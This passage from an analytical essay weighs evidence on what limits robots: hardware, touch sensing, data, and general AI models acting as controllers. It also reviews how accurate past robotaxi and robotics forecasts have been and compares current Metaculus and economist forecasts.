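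He illustrates the point with two films of a woman lighting a match. Normally it took her seven seconds. With numbed fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. She still managed to light it, though she could feel with the rest of her hand. The films are good evidence that touch makes people faster and more reliable, but weaker evidence that a robot can't do such jobs without touch.

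Robot hands have other weaknesses. Inference Magazine reports that an average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand, while the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 could hold nine and the Shadow dexterous hand only four. Brooks adds that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. The two-fingered gripper, which dates from the mid-1960s, is still the most common robot hand.

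That simple gripper also provides the best evidence against him. Physical Intelligence's robots turned a key and spread peanut butter with grippers and no sense of force. Binder points to amputees who farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. The comparison is imperfect because the wearer can still feel weight and resistance through the rest of the arm. Binder also notes that engineers can attach a tool directly to a robot's arm instead of giving it a human hand, which should work well in new factories but less well in homes or on old equipment.

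Researchers have also started to record touch. *Ego2Real* (2026) teaches robots two-handed skills from first-person recordings that combine vision and touch. If recordings like these become common, Brooks's objection to the data will weaken, but robots will still need hands that can sense touch.

Read expects AI companies' robots to be transformative at first and then to reach the limits of their hardware. Inference Magazine likewise argues that perfect control would let today's machines do some useful jobs, but not every human task. This seems the most defensible version of the view that hardware limits robots, because it allows for rapid early progress and still explains why the last tasks could take much longer.

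ARIA is funding work on some of the missing hardware, including electronic skin, artificial muscles and clutches that would let several joints share one gearbox. Inference Magazine argues that very capable AI could suggest better designs for such hardware, but that someone would still have to build them and test, for example, whether a touch sensor survives a month of intense use. If a new sensor needed five rounds of month-long tests, testing alone would take five months, however fast AI produced the designs. Companies could test many designs at once, though, so this argument better supports a delay of months or years than one of decades.

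### How general models could leapfrog robotics

The Foundation for American Innovation published Michael's argument in August as *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026). It begins by explaining why better language models had done so little for robots. Developers usually build a small vision-language model into their robot model to recognise objects and interpret instructions. Physical Intelligence's π0 used one with 3 billion parameters, and Figure's Helix used one with 7 billion. Once this component does its job reliably, replacing it with a more capable one doesn't improve the robot's movements.

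Michael suggests several ways in which much more capable general models could change this:

- They could control robots themselves, either directly or by giving orders to smaller, faster models.
- They could build simulations accurate enough to train robots for delicate contact.
- They could work out robot movements from existing videos.
- They could invent better training methods.

None of these would necessarily require much new data from real robots, so forecasters who extrapolated from the growth of robot datasets could miss a sudden improvement.

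The ideas about simulation and video respond directly to Goldberg, but they are speculative. A model can't deduce the friction of a particular worn plate from general knowledge. It might train a robot on so many possible plates that the exact friction hardly mattered, but nobody has shown that this would work for the full range of household objects.

Michael gives two reasons to doubt that much better AI models would solve robotics. Robots may need physical data that no model can infer, and coding agents had not yet dramatically sped up robotics. Ordinary robot models might also become good enough before general models change anything.

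Direct control soon became much easier to evaluate. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 4 September, less than three weeks after the article appeared, and researchers quickly connected it to robots.

### General models at the controls

Earlier experiments had tested whether AI could help people program robots. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees with no robotics expertise worked in two teams to make robot dogs fetch beach balls. The team with access to the company's Claude model took about half as long as the other team.

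In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) then gave a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, most of the same tasks to do alone. It finished four of them, all programming tasks such as connecting to the robot dog's camera, in 9 minutes 35 seconds. The team that had used Claude took 181 minutes, and the team without it took 361. The model still couldn't steer the ball back under control, which people had done with a handheld controller. The experiment shows that AI can remove much of the programming work in robotics, but it provides little evidence about physical skill.

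Leet and colleagues tested physical skill more directly. They gave nine general models control of a real two-armed robot on six tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Before each move, the model received updated camera images and the arms' positions, then chose where each gripper should go next. It had 40 moves to finish, with partial credit for partial progress.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best average score, 48%, with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 just behind. From July to October, the record score doubled about every 54 days. That pace can't last, because a score of 48% can double only once. The trend is also based on a handful of record-setting models, and one of the tested models, GPT-6 Astra, graded the attempts.

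One task was to stack bowls with walls so thin that the gripper's reading was the same whether it held a bowl or nothing. The five stronger models checked whether they had a bowl by trying to lift it, and each completed the task in at least 70% of its attempts. The four weaker models often misread the gripper, and none succeeded in more than 25% of its attempts. Better reasoning made up for some of the missing sense of touch, as Binder would predict.

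In the bottle-standing task, by contrast, the bottles were so far away that the arms had to stretch almost to their limit, and the grippers could tilt only slightly. The models stood up one bottle in six of 180 attempts and never stood up two. Moving the robot closer might have helped more than using a better model.

Other tests also found large differences between successive models. In *RoboARCade* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 14% of the time on 22 tasks, while GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks later, succeeded about 50% of the time with the same control software. In *VIA* (2026), which used easier tasks, the same two models scored 73% and 100%. New general models can now clearly improve robot control, at least for simple handling. This strongly supports the first of Michael's routes, although outsiders can't check how much robot data OpenAI used in training.

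*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) provides the most useful evidence for separating the four views. In simulation, it compared GPT-6 Astra with π0.5, Physical Intelligence's robot model, and then combined the two by having Astra review and correct the movements that π0.5 proposed.

| Simulated tasks | π0.5 alone | GPT-6 Astra alone | Both together |
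| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly simple picking with one arm (success rate) | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| Harder tasks with two arms (success rate) | 16% | 26% | 48% |
| Tasks using hands with fingers (score out of 100) | 44 | 17 | 62 |

Astra did far better than π0.5 on the simple tasks, where π0.5 had no training for the particular test. On the tasks with fingers, π0.5 had learned from 100 demonstrations of each task and did far better than Astra alone. Task-specific data therefore still matters for fine finger control, as Goldberg would expect. Combining the two gave the highest score on the finger tasks, even though Astra supplied only 12% of the movements.

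Speed is another reason to combine general models with specialised controllers. Astra needed 250 decisions, averaging 40 seconds each, to control a simulated walking robot for 30 seconds. The simulation had to pause for nearly three hours of computing, and the robot didn't reach its goal in any of five attempts. A real humanoid would have fallen over, because balancing requires hundreds to thousands of adjustments a second. General models are therefore more likely to direct fast specialised controllers than to replace them any time soon.

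Results on real robots vary widely. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports 14 successes in 14 attempts at 12 tasks with one two-armed robot, including folding a T-shirt. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), the same model fully completed only one of 33 recorded attempts, also across 12 tasks. Leet and colleagues explain that the researchers stopped that test because the model kept giving unsafe commands that damaged the hardware. The two tests used different robots, tasks and control methods. Even 14 successes in 14 attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%, so neither test gives a reliable estimate of what Astra could do in a factory.

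A model trained on enormous amounts of other data may need very little robot data to do simple jobs. In a test described in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 40% of 25 real attempts without an example and 80% of another 25 after one demonstration of a similar task.

The way a model controls the robot matters too. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) compares an agent built on GPT-6 Astra with the same model steering the gripper directly in simulation. The agent sorted objects correctly 98% of the time, compared with 56% for direct steering, but succeeded only 34% of the time when picking objects from a conveyor. *CaP-X* (2026) tested 12 models that wrote robot programs and found that success fell when researchers removed the functions people had written for them. Newer agents may depend less on this help. The system in *Make Code as Policy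 Great Again* (2026) uses coding agents to write, test and revise the robot's tools.

Controlling robots this way is still slow and expensive. In RoboARCade, a successful attempt with Astra's cheaper control method took about 28 minutes and cost $7.56. In the test by Leet and colleagues, the fastest set-up completed a step every 1.1 minutes but cost $4.51 per step. Gemini 4 Argon sometimes took so long to choose a move that an arm overheated while holding its position.

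### Observations that would separate the four views

General models have made Binder's and Michael's views more plausible for simple handling since September. The evidence on fingers, walking and long use is much less favourable to them. These observations would help to settle the rest:

| View | More likely if | Less likely if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binder: general AI brings capable robots | General models learn to do whatever skilled teleoperators can do with the same robots | AI takes over most remote office work but still can't operate robots well |
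| Goldberg: data is the limit | Success depends mainly on how much data robots have for similar tasks, whichever general model they use | Robots learn many delicate tasks from a few demonstrations or from simulation alone |
| Brooks and Read: bodies are the limit | People and AI fail at the same tasks until engineers improve the robot's hands or sensors | Robots with cameras and simple grippers do delicate work at human speed for months |
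| Michael: the link could form suddenly | One new general model greatly improves many kinds of robot at once, including at tasks with fingers | Several generations of general models bring only small gains beyond simple handling |

Researchers could test all four views with one difficult task, such as inserting a plug. GPT-6 Astra failed all five attempts with a real robot arm, while CATL says its humanoids connect battery plugs with 99% reliability. If that figure is right, some robot bodies can do the job, but the two results come from different robots and plugs.

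A better experiment would use one robot and one set of unfamiliar plugs. An expert teleoperator would first try to insert the plugs, to show whether the robot's body was good enough. Next, researchers would test each new general model without extra data, then after 100 demonstrations, and then with touch sensors on the gripper. The change that raised the success rate most would show what had been missing for that task. Running the best version for a month would also show how often it broke down and what each successful insertion cost.

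## How accurate have forecasts about robots been, and what is forecast now?

Experiments to show what limits robots could take years, but the dates in many old robot forecasts have already passed. Self-driving cars have the fullest record because so many executives gave dates in public. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 such predictions from around 2017. Eighteen were for dates up to the end of 2025, some of them years earlier, and none of those eighteen had come true by then.

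The executives were predicting something more ambitious than today's robotaxis. In 2017, "self-driving" generally meant that a car, often a family's own, could take its passengers wherever they wanted with nobody driving it, either on board or remotely.

The list shows that the car industry was badly wrong, but it is weaker evidence about robot forecasts in general. Brooks, who doubted the promises at the time, chose which ones to include, and the executives had an incentive to impress investors. Most of the 18 failed predictions also depended on the same thing, software that could cope with rare events on the road. If each prediction had had an independent 50% chance of coming true, all 18 would fail only about once in 262,000 tries. But if the software alone had a 50% chance of arriving in time, it would not be very surprising for all 18 to fail.

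### Robotaxis at the end of 2026

Waymo, part of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs by far the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. By the end of October it operated in 15 American cities and listed 15 more as "up next" (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024.

Waymo gave a record 1.53 million rides in California alone in September 2026, according to state data cited in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That is about 357,000 rides a week, only about 8% above the weekly peak in April.

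These cars drive themselves, though people still help them. In the third quarter, Waymo's remote staff assisted stopped cars in California 161,824 times, or about once every 25 rides or 206 miles. In January, Brooks had reported a belief that robotaxis needed remote advice every few miles. The state's figure suggests they need it far less often, unless staff also often advise cars that haven't stopped.

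A fleet of self-driving cars needs enough staff for the times when many cars need help at once, which costs more than the average rate of help implies. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights. They sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests came at once that the replies were late and the waiting cars blocked the streets.

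Collisions have become rarer. Waymo reported 201 in California in the third quarter, down from 291 in the second, although its cars drove 18% more miles. The rate was 6 per million miles, including the lightest contact. The recent trouble has come from unusual situations:

- **Closed freeway lanes.** Waymo counted 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November in which its cars entered closed lanes. No one was hurt, but California banned the cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its cars, as reported by Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.
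- **Police hand signals.** A separate recall of the whole fleet covers cars that don't stay stopped when an officer tells them to. Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of November.
- **School buses.** Waymo updated its software in 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. On 6 November federal regulators began to examine whether the update had worked, since most of the reported incidents came after it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

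Human drivers handle all three situations without special practice. The incidents support Timothy B. Lee's argument that nobody can predict when a system that handles 99% of cases will handle 99.99%. They also show that a low accident rate doesn't guarantee permission to operate.

A popular service may still be unprofitable. Waymo drove nearly 48% of its California miles in the third quarter without a rider. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo had an operating loss of $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million that quarter, though the division also includes other businesses.

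The executives of 2017 were too optimistic by many years, and the taxi service that eventually launched was supervised and limited to selected cities. But people who concluded from the missed forecasts that driverless taxis were impossible were also wrong.

### Brooks's predictions of 2018

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. For most, he gave the earliest year the event would happen, and for a few he also gave the latest. In the summer of 2026, he gave early verdicts on several of them in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. The table shows how the main robot predictions stand.

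| Prediction | Brooks's date | Position in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless taxis with fixed stops in a major US city | 2021 or later | Correct |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city that stop wherever the rider wants | 2032 or later | San Francisco had something close by 2024, with remote helpers |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 or later | Very likely correct |
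| A major city reserves a sizeable area for driverless cars | 2027 to 2031 | No US city has plans, so probably too early |
| A laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home, including steps and clutter | 2026 or later | No demonstration by summer |
| A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | 2028 or later | No solid demonstration of even one task, by Brooks's account |
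| A laboratory robot that carries a package from a vehicle into a house | 2025 or later | No plausible demonstration by summer |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Undecided |

Brooks concludes that his predictions held up well and that he was "a little too optimistic" overall. That is impressive, since many readers in 2018 thought him very pessimistic. But "no earlier than" is an easy standard for a sceptic to meet. His prediction about helping the elderly would be correct if such a robot arrived in 2028, in 2060 or never. Someone who had predicted "no earlier than 2100" for that robot, and for the items about package delivery and cluttered homes, would also have made no mistakes so far, without giving readers any useful information. The predictions that also give a latest year are more informative, but few of them concern robots.

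Brooks was most clearly too pessimistic about taxis that stop wherever the rider wants. He admits that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like this eight years before his date. He doesn't count it as a full miss because remote staff help the cars and Waymo still chooses some of the stopping places. Both objections are accurate, and his 2018 wording did require a driverless service. But his list would have misled a passenger who wanted to know when a car with no driver in it would take them across town.

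He also underestimated Waymo's expansion this year. In the summer he expected the company to go from five cities to ten in 2026, and he argued that it couldn't then grow to 50 in 2027. Waymo had already reached 15 by the end of October. He is probably still right that it won't reach 50 in 2027, because opening in all 15 of the cities that Waymo lists next would bring the total to only 30.

Waymo was too optimistic about the same expansion. In February, when it served six metropolitan areas, it raised money that it said would help it enter more than 20 additional cities during 2026. It scheduled the start of a commercial service in London for September, but by the middle of that month it had no permit, according to Popa (2026), in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*.

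Brooks says he nearly made a wrong forecast about Bitcoin. At the end of 2017 he almost predicted when its price would fall to $200, but he left the prediction out because he had no expertise in the subject.

Brooks was more surprised by SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which is hardware he does understand. It had launched 46 times when he made his predictions, and 582 times by the start of 2026. The total grew by about 38% a year for eight years, which Brooks writes that he did not foresee. Complicated machines can therefore spread faster than an experienced engineer expects. But even the Falcon 9 total doubled only every 2.2 years, while humanoid makers have been doubling their output in well under a year.

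### Forecasts that were too cautious

Benjie Holson expected his household challenges for humanoids to take years, but he was clearly wrong, as Physical Intelligence completed most of them within months. That forecast was about first successes rather than reliable performance, so his separate forecast that home robots were 15 years away could still turn out to be right.

Investment in humanoids also grew faster than some analysts expected. The yearly State of AI report predicted that it would trail off because humanoid makers were struggling to find products customers wanted. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* acknowledges that investment instead roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. Figure alone raised more than $1 billion, at a valuation 15 times that of its previous round.

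The post's explanation is convincing. The forecast assumed that investors would wait for evidence of useful work, but they were paying for the chance that robot foundation models would make such work possible. Rising investment is therefore poor evidence that robots have become more capable. The doubts about the robots may still prove correct even though the funding forecast was wrong, since most humanoids sold this year went into entertainment, research and data collection.

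Surveys have an advantage over these examples because the organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach many different milestones. The typical respondent gave even odds that by about 2022 a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as an employee in a clothes shop. The typical respondent also gave even odds that by about 2028 a two-legged robot could beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres of city streets.

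Robots are still well behind shop employees at folding laundry, since Figure's and Physical Intelligence's machines fold far more slowly than people. DYNA's robots fold towels reliably for paying customers, but the researchers were asked about laundry in general, and speed counted. Their forecast was at least four years too optimistic.

Survey respondents were probably too pessimistic about running. In April 2025, the fastest robot in Beijing's humanoid half marathon took about two hours and 40 minutes, a time many amateur runners could beat. A year later, the winner took about 50 minutes, several minutes less than the human world record. It averaged about 12 minutes per 5 kilometres, faster than any person has ever run that distance. Nobody has staged the exact race described in the survey, but robots now seem to have the speed and endurance for it, about two years earlier than forecast.

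The researchers thus expected robots to fold laundry six years before they ran the race, but the race came first. Moravec's paradox would have helped them only partly. It correctly implies that folding clothes is harder than it looks, but it implies the same about running, which is also an ancient skill that people find natural. The difference is easier to explain by how well training in simulation works, which is well for running but poorly for handling cloth. A runner also repeats nearly the same movement thousands of times, while every heap of laundry is different.

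### What can so few cases show?

Forecasts were often too cautious about first demonstrations, running speed and investment, but often too optimistic about robots doing useful work reliably in ordinary places without much help. This may be because a demonstration only has to succeed once, in conditions the developer can choose, while a robot in service must also handle conditions the developer didn't choose.

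It is still only a hypothesis. The sample contains perhaps a dozen distinct cases, most of them well known because somebody was badly wrong. People rarely write about accurate predictions of modest progress, such as a 10% improvement in a warehouse robot. Executives, sceptics and academic researchers also had different reasons to lean towards optimism or pessimism. The cases are enough to reject the simple rules that robots always arrive later than forecast and that experts always underestimate AI, but not to work out how many years to add to or subtract from a new forecast.

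Most of the old forecasts also lack probabilities. Someone who says something will happen by 2030 might mean a 55% chance or a 95% chance, and a miss would count against them much more in the second case. Measuring how accurate forecasters' probabilities are would require collecting many forecasts that state them and scoring every one, including the dull ones.

### Prototypes, products and economic effects

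Current forecasts often include numbers, but they concern very different events. One useful way to sort them is by the four processes Brooks describes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, which run at different speeds. He thinks people make bad predictions because they jump between these processes.

1. **Research.** A new idea takes ten to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer.
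2. **Hype.** Public excitement and investment can rise within months and disappear just as fast.
3. **Deployment at scale.** Even software usually takes 20 years or more to spread widely after it works, and hardware takes longer.
4. **Economic change.** Technologies that reshaped the world economy, such as electricity in the home and container shipping, needed more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use.

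Self-driving cars fit this account well. Brooks heard a talk in 1987 about one driving on a German freeway, and he rode in a predecessor of Waymo's cars in 2012, but robotaxis are still a tiny share of American traffic.

The categories are more reliable than the durations. Brooks chose his examples, and they come from a world in which people did all the research, factory building and repairs. If robots or very capable AI took over much of that work, deployment could go faster. Believers in an industrial explosion expect this, so the history of electricity doesn't settle the argument against them. Still, none of them can point to a past technology that went from laboratory to economic transformation in ten years. Cotra's and Lee's estimates for self-sufficient AI, around ten years and 50 years, differ largely because they expect deployment to take different amounts of time.

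### Current forecasts

Most public forecasts about robots come from the crowd forecasting platform Metaculus, and the crowds are small. Only 18 people had contributed to *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024), a question about robots that can change a baby's nappy, and 19 had contributed to *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*. Metaculus has also announced a robotics series with Epoch AI and lists related questions about households and company valuations.

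Older estimates may be out of date because opinion has shifted quickly. In Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*, the crowd's estimate of the chance that a cheap robot able to learn from video would be on sale before 2030 rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% by July 2026. The sales estimate in Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) is also from October 2025, and the prediction market figure in *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* is from December 2025. Both predate Figure's test in 30 unfamiliar homes.

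The table also includes estimates by economists from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

| What the forecast concerns | Question | Estimate | Source and date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prototype | When will a machine match a kindergartner at building with LEGO? | March 2027 | Metaculus, October 2025 |
| Prototype | When will a reliable, general household robot exist? | August 2032 | Metaculus, October 2025 |
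| Prototype | Will a reliable, general household robot exist before 2030? | 49% | *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, December 2025 |
| First product | Will a general-purpose robot that learns tasks from video cost under $20,000 before 2030? | 74% | Metaculus, July 2026 |
| First product | When will robots on sale be able to build a personal computer on their own? | August 2030 | Metaculus, June 2026 |
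| First product | When will a robot on sale to the public safely change a nappy unaided? | July 2041 | Metaculus, October 2025 |
| Investment | How many robotics companies will reach a value above $100 billion before 2032? | 4.5 | Metaculus, July 2026 |
| Wide use | How many humanoids for domestic tasks will makers sell worldwide before 2031? | 3.47 million | Metaculus, October 2025 |
| Wide use | Will robots spread widely among US households before 2033? | 3.8 criteria met | Metaculus, July 2026 |
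| Ability across AI and robotics | Will 2030 best match a scenario with AI that outperforms people at many tasks and robots that do nearly all home and industrial tasks faster than people? | 14% | Forecasting Research Institute, October 2025 to February 2026 |
| Economic effect | How fast would the US economy grow each year up to 2050 in that scenario? | 3.5% | Forecasting Research Institute, October 2025 to February 2026 |

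Forecasts differ even for nearly the same event. Metaculus forecasters gave a range from April 2029 to June 2038 for the household robot. Metaculus ranges normally cover the middle half of the crowd's forecast, which would imply a roughly 30% chance that such a robot arrives before 2030. The prediction market's probability was 49%. The forecasts may differ because the two questions have different rules about what counts as "reliable" and "general", or simply because different people made them.

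The LEGO forecast's range began in April 2025, six months before the date of the estimate. The crowd therefore gave some probability to dates that had already passed. This suggests that some forecasters hadn't updated their forecasts, unless they expected to discover later that a machine had already succeeded.

The forecasts of sales and of ability are also somewhat at odds. In October 2025, Metaculus users expected people to buy about 3.5 million domestic humanoids before 2031, but didn't expect a reliable household robot until 2032. Both forecasts could come true if millions of households bought unreliable robots or accepted remote operators, as NEO's makers are asking their first customers to do. Those sales would then be weak evidence of autonomy.

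Sales of 3.5 million also look high beside other forecasts. The market research firm IDC expects makers to ship about 510,000 humanoids of every kind in 2030. If shipments grew steadily to that level from this year's roughly 54,000, they would total about 1.1 million from 2026 to 2030. The crowd expected about three times as many in homes alone. The crowd's forecast would be closer to the truth if robots became very useful soon. Epoch AI considers it plausible that makers could produce 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027.

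Some company leaders expect far more. Brooks mentions the head of a humanoid company who says the robots will be in 10% of American households by 2030. That would be about 13 million robots, more than ten times the worldwide total implied by IDC's forecast. This prediction resembles the executives' 2017 promises about self-driving cars more than the other forecasts here do.

The price question is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because a robot that learned new tasks from video and cost $19,000 would qualify even if it failed half the time. The 74% therefore isn't directly comparable with the 49% for a reliable household robot, since the two groups were forecasting different kinds of progress. The computer-building question is stricter, because it requires a robot on sale to fit small parts and route cables inside a case. In February, Epoch AI's researchers rated connecting those cables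 as a task that robots could do only in a laboratory and with severe limits. Going from there to a commercial product by August 2030 would be very fast by Brooks's standards.

### The economists' 14%

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 560 people to estimate which of several scenarios the world in 2030 would most resemble. They were 69 prominent economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 forecasters with excellent records, and 401 members of the public. In the rapid scenario, robots move easily around any home, do tasks there faster and more reliably than people, and perform every task in autonomous factories. Economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14%, and gave 47% to a moderate scenario in which robots can find their way around homes and perform basic tasks.

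The 14% is the economists' probability for the rapid scenario as a whole, so it should not be quoted as their probability of capable robots. The scenario also includes AI that outperforms every software engineer, writes prize-winning novels and runs companies as well as a very competent chief executive. Software and robots may well advance at different speeds. If AI in 2030 could do all the office work in the rapid scenario but robots could still only tidy rooms, a respondent would have to decide which part of the description mattered more. The 14% may therefore include some outcomes without capable robots and exclude some with excellent robots but less impressive software.

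Robots like those in the moderate scenario already look close. This September, after the survey had ended, Figure's humanoids completed 56% of their household trials in new homes. Whether that counts as performing basic tasks depends on how reliable the robots must be, which the scenario's summary doesn't specify. The rapid scenario's robots are much further away, because there is no evidence yet that a robot can do most household or factory tasks at human speed.

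The economists' median forecast for the rapid scenario was that the American economy would grow by 3.5% a year up to 2050, compared with 2.5% if AI progressed as they expected. Output in 2050 would then be 25% larger. Labour force participation would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55%, but only about half of that fall would be due to AI.

An economy that grows at 3.5% a year doubles in 20 years. In Damon Binder's model, a fully automated economy doubles every two to three years, even after allowing for consumption and construction delays. The two forecasts assume similar robots but differ enormously about their economic effects. The economists' 80% intervals for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%, but even 7% growth means a doubling time of ten years.

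Some economists pointed out that earlier technologies, such as electricity and personal computers, took decades to raise productivity. Others argued that power plants and robot factories take years to build, or that no developed country has sustained growth above 10%. These are good reasons to expect a slow start, but they are less persuasive for 2050, which would leave 20 years to use robots that could already do nearly all industrial work in 2030. Historical growth rates come from economies that couldn't manufacture more workers, and the institute's summary of the economists' reasons doesn't mention robots building more robots.

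Taking that possibility into account doesn't by itself make Binder's figure a better forecast. He assumes that machines can do all the necessary work, including repairs and outdoor construction, while the survey's scenario covers only industrial tasks, and not quite all of them. But 3.5% annual growth from 2030 to 2050 only doubles output, far below the 20-fold ceiling that would apply if people still did 5% of the work. The economists' median therefore implies that something other than the remaining human work would limit growth.

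Scenarios are another kind of conditional forecast. In AI 2027, the AI Futures Project describes superhuman AI systems directing a rapid expansion of robot factories in 2028. The expansion depends on the AI, so anyone who expects superhuman AI later should expect the robots later too. One could also accept the date for AI but reject the date for robots, on the grounds that even superhuman designers would have to wait for factories, parts and tests. The scenario gives a detailed sequence of events but no separate probability for the step from superhuman AI to rapid robot production.

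### Jobs for labourers and movers

Employment in manual work is an economic effect that forecasters can check soon. Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers* compares American employment in these jobs with its 2025 level, with forecasts for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* collects reasons that repeat much of the wider debate. Ľuboš Saloky, a professional forecaster for the platform, considers humanoids experimental because they are slow, expensive and not yet dexterous enough. Nathan Metzger, also a professional forecaster there, thinks it nearly inevitable that several companies will sell competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030. Yann Riviere adds that eliminating 7 million jobs would take a great many robots.

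Saloky and Metzger could both be right, since Saloky describes today's machines and Metzger describes products that may be on sale in three years. Riviere's point limits how much Metzger's prediction could affect employment by 2030. If each robot replaced one worker, building enough humanoids to fill 7 million jobs would take about 130 years at this year's production rate, or about a year at the rate that Epoch AI calls plausible for the end of 2030. So even if good warehouse robots arrive on Metzger's schedule, a large fall in these jobs is much easier to imagine by 2035 than by 2030. Simpler machines such as conveyors and robotic arms could remove some of the jobs sooner.

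Employment figures will also be an imperfect test. The number of labourers and movers can fall because trade slows or people buy fewer goods, and it can rise if cheaper deliveries increase demand, even while robots do a growing share of the lifting. The hours people work per thousand parcels or pallets moved would be closer to what the forecasters are trying to predict.

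## How should forecasters without robotics training make claims about robots?

A forecast of warehouse jobs in 2030 depends on how AI develops, what robots can do, how many robots factories can build, and what employers will pay for. Hardly anyone knows all four subjects well. Coefficient Giving's note claims that almost nobody connects robotics with the larger AI forecasts, and some forecasters' accounts of their own work support this.

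### How much robotics is in the forecasts

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) lists what the group will track for the rest of the year: studies of how much AI speeds up AI research, the revenues and valuations of AI companies, the length of the coding tasks that models can complete, and other benchmarks. The list includes no measure of robots, although the group's scenario has robot factories expanding rapidly in 2028. That was a reasonable choice for 2026, because the scenario's robots arrive only after AI has automated research. But someone who followed only these indicators wouldn't notice if robots fell years behind the software.

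In July the AI Futures Project published a list of research it wanted others to do, including work on robot doubling times in realistic scenarios. It called Damon Binder's series the best analysis it knew of. The request appears under economics, where the group admits "We aren't economists" and describes its own model as scrappy. The list doesn't include research on which jobs robots will be able to do. Binder's growth calculations don't cover this either, because they assume full automation. A forecaster who borrows his doubling times still needs an estimate of robots' abilities from another source.

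Informal discussions show the same gap. In an online discussion of Benjamin Todd's estimate of a billion robots a year, one commenter thought software was the bottleneck for dexterous hands, but added "I'm not an expert." Another asked anyone who knew more about manufacturing how easily car factories could switch to making robots. A third had often flown to Monterrey, a Mexican city full of new factories, on planes carrying mostly technicians, many of them going to service automated equipment, and pointed out that the estimate left out the cost of servicing the robots. People with practical experience can therefore notice what a forecast leaves out, as well as improve the numbers it includes.

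In 2024 a forum user asked whether robotics is bottlenecked on hardware or software. The user had long assumed it was hardware, until someone at a meetup said it was software. One commenter blamed the machines for being fragile, slow and rigid. Another said the problem was that people are still much cheaper than robots for many jobs, rather than hardware or software. These answers draw on different kinds of knowledge, so a roboticist who builds robot hands may know little about wages.

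Epoch AI has gone further in consulting experts. Yann Rivière, who co-wrote its assessment of 14 robot tasks, is a professional forecaster. He and Denain based their estimate of warehouse robots' reliability on interviews with roboticists, since company videos wouldn't have provided it, and two outside readers, Chris Paxton and Jeremy Collins, gave them feedback. Readers could weigh the estimate more easily if they knew how many people were interviewed and who employed them.

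### What roboticists may miss

Roboticists' expertise has limits too, because they seldom work out what would happen if AI research became much faster. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review links the speed of robot progress to good training data and to how well engineers combine foundation models, simulation and an understanding of the physical world. These are sensible things to watch, but the review's summary doesn't address how quickly they would improve if AI did most of the research.

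Brooks's case for slow deployment has the same gap, because his evidence comes from companies run by people. His examples include a Waymo car that dropped him at the wrong place after he had spent more than 20 minutes with customer support. A company with a million AI engineers might fix such problems much sooner, though they would still have to wait for parts and permits.

In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's work, one participant argued that if AI companies are close to automating AI research, they are probably also close to having robots that can build and run power plants and mines. Someone with long experience in factories replied that even folding sheet metal is extremely difficult for machine learning. The first participant didn't explain how faster research would produce a machine that can fold metal. The second supported a slow timeline with the histories of SpaceX and Uber,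 but people ran those companies without AI that could automate research, and the second participant didn't address how such AI might change the pace.

Inference Magazine tried to consider AI and robots together. It argued that today's hardware will limit robots, even assuming that superintelligent AI already has entirely realistic simulations and the best possible learning algorithm. Other forecasters can dispute the conclusion, but they can see which assumptions about AI and robots it uses.

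Many roboticists also have something to gain from a particular answer. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, says in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that a lack of intelligence has always held robots back. Fortune (2024) warned that Brad Porter, a critic of legged robots, "isn't exactly a neutral observer" because his start-up builds wheeled robots.

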